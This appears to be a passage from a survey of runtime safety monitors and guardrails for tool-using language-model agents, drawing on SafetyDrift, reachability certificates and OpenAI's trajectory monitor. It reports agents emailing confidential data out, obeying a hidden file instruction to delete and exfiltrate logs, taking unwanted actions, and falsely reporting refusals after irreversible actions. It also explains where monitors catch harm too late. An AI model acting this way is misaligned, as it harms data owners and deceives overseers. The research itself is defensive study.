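*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a Markov chain to agents doing office and technical work. In a typical failure, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. The method tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules map these facts to one of five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation.

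Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model on 40 simulated tasks. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 on data handling, 4 of 90 on system administration and 2 of 67 on debugging. In communication tasks, even an agent at the mild risk level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. They call such states points of no return, but the states are not irrecoverable in the sense used for the braking car, because the agent could still not send the email. The chain predicts what this agent usually does, just as a critic estimates the current policy's risk.

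On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 and raised 13 false alarms. But if the test runs had the same mix of tasks as the whole set, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would also catch about 36 violations and raise about 4 false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori don't compare their monitor with such a rule, so the test doesn't show how much the step-by-step estimate adds beyond the type of task.

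### Learning when recovery is still possible

A guardrail is a check on a model's inputs or outputs. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, treat it as a sequential control problem. They define failure by what happens in the world and train a small language model to estimate the safety value from text. The training uses the discounted equation described earlier, with the signs reversed. The same model also supplies a recovery action when the agent's choice is too dangerous.

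One test involves a shopping agent with a budget of $50 that can remove at most five items from a full cart before checkout. If every item costs $12, an agent with nine items in the cart can still get the total down to $48. With ten items, the lowest possible total is $60, so adding the tenth makes overspending unavoidable, even though the agent has not yet paid for anything. The guardrail, a small model, kept the total within budget from seven of eight starting carts, up from five before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, also managed seven.

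In the main test, a language model steered a simulated car from written descriptions of its position and the obstacles. When the guardrail did all the steering, the car reached its goal safely in 77 percent of runs, compared with 40 percent for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. A version of the guardrail with access to the car's true state succeeded in 85 percent of runs.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next state would be a collision. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 82 percent of runs when it steered from the start, but the combination did little better than the unprotected agent. The monitor flagged danger too late for the recovery policy to help, and a one-step check in a language-model agent fails in the same way. The full guardrail intervened earlier, but it overestimated how often its recovery policy would succeed,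 and it rejected only 56 percent of the actions from which that policy went on to fail.

### A bound that holds for any model

The Markov chains above describe a particular agent, so the designers have to fit them again when the language model changes. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this by modelling the tools instead. Their filter lists which tool calls an agent may make in each state. It always permits a call that ends the run and hands control to a person. Let $D(s)$ be the permitted calls. The probability of irreversible harm within $k$ steps is at most

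$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

with a value of 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after the run has ended safely. Earlier calculations of probabilistic reachability took the minimum over actions, because they asked how safe the agent could be. That question is trivial here, since stopping always brings the risk to zero. Baheri and Wei take the maximum because they don't trust the model to choose well among the permitted calls.

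The agent with the customer list has a two-step risk of 1 if the filter permits every action, because the agent could delete the backup and then overwrite the original. If the filter forbids overwriting whenever no backup exists, the risk is 0 for any number of steps.

The probabilities come from logs, so the calculation allows for error. For a call with $n$ logged results and $m$ possible outcomes, the true probabilities may differ from the logged ones by a total of up to

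$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^{m}-2)R}{\delta}}$$

where $R$ is the number of combinations of state and call, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 4,000 results, two outcomes, 96 combinations and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.064, so the calculation raises the probability of the worse outcome by up to 3.2 percentage points. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, it assumes the worst outcome that the engineer has listed as possible.

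This assumption was decisive in a simulated file system where the logs came from a careful agent and contained no harmful sequences. A filter that treated unseen outcomes as impossible assigned zero risk, yet an adversary caused harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented the harm by forbidding about 4 percent of the combinations. They also ran seven agents for 150 episodes each, and in some episodes a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from 0 to 85 percent, depending on the agent. None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter ended in harm, so each agent's rate of harm with the filter is below 2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

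The sandbox had only six kinds of tool call. The guarantee also depends on the chosen facts including everything relevant about the past. If different histories with the same facts can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of $\eta$, the bound over $T$ steps rises by up to $T\eta/2$. With $\eta=0.02$ and the sandbox's limit of ten steps, the increase can be as much as 10 percentage points, twice the risk budget of 5 percent.

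### Detection during a run and judgement before a step

A monitor that reviews a run in progress can prevent only the steps that the agent hasn't yet taken. If it pauses the agent after the backup is deleted but before the customer list is overwritten, the list survives. If it pauses the agent after the overwrite, the list is permanently lost, even though the monitor correctly detected the problem. The risk judgement therefore has to be complete before the irreversible step, for the same reason that the braking car needs its risk estimate before it accelerates.

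OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

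OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. In its post, OpenAI gave no detection rates and didn't say whether the monitor finishes its review before each action runs. The post therefore supports monitoring sequences of actions, but doesn't show how often the monitor would stop an irreversible step in time.

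Researchers often score monitors on complete recordings. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), the benchmarks TraceSafe and ATBench do this. A monitor with a high score can recognise a harmful run, but it might do so only after the harm. *ToolSafe* (2026) instead assesses each proposed tool call together with the preceding history. An agent's own account of what it did cannot replace this assessment, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that carried out an irreversible action and then reported that they had refused.

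Checking every tool call takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones can't be undone. *POLAR* (2026) searches for later calls that would reverse a given one and scores the result. An exact reversal can score 1, compensation that loses 10 percent scores 0.9, and an effect nobody can undo scores 0.

Other guardrails use a second language model to predict an action's consequences. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the agent these predictions as optional advice with requiring a check before each eligible action. The table shows scores out of 100 on software tasks for two of the four models tested.

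| Use of predictions | Qwen3.5-27B, safety | Qwen3.5-27B, completion | GPT-5.6 Terra, safety | GPT-5.6 Terra, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.8 | 83.6 | 72.5 | 89.8 |
| optional advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| required check | 85.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 | 85.2 |

The required check improved safety on these tasks for all four models, but the agents processed 6.3 times as much text. On household tasks, the check raised the share completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three. Predictions further ahead also missed more risks. Overall accuracy can hide these misses, because if 5 percent of steps are risky, a predictor that labels every step safe is still 95 percent accurate.

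Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions for Qwen with the results of actually running each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Reversing the content of the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but lowered the completion score to 13.7, which shows that a guardrail can look safe largely because it keeps the agent from completing its tasks.

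### What does not carry over from control

The braking car's recoverable set followed from known dynamics, but an agent's tools may give different results because a website has changed or a colleague has edited the same file. Baheri and Wei's method requires an engineer to list every possible result of each call, and its guarantee fails if the list omits one. A short description of the state may also leave out relevant history. When Dhodapkar and Pishori included the previous risk level along with the current one, their next-step predictions became more accurate, rising from 75 to 82 percent, but the monitor caught no more violations.

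There is also no agreed constraint function. It is easy to tell whether a car has hit a wall, but deleting a file may be harmful or may be what the agent was asked to do. *SafetyDrift* counts any email sent after the agent has read sensitive data as a violation, even if the agent removed that data from the message, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless. Pandya and colleagues train their guardrail for one fixed definition of failure and leave definitions that vary between users to later work.

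Backward induction tests every action, which is easy when a driver has only three. A single tool that runs commands can list a directory or erase it, and *SafetyDrift* gives both actions the same risk. When the set of actions is open-ended, nobody can prove a state irrecoverable by trying them all, but finding one safe way out is enough to prove it recoverable. For software, that way out is often to stop, but a robot that stops with the stove on can still cause a fire.

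The estimates hold only for runs like those sampled. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that their stronger statistical guarantee would require 530 to 100,000 runs for a household model, far more than the 30 they used. Even then, the guarantee would not cover a new task or a different language model. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar violation rates with a second model, Claude Haiku, but in only 19 runs. Baheri and Wei's bound still holds if the model changes, but not if the agent gets a new tool or its permissions change.
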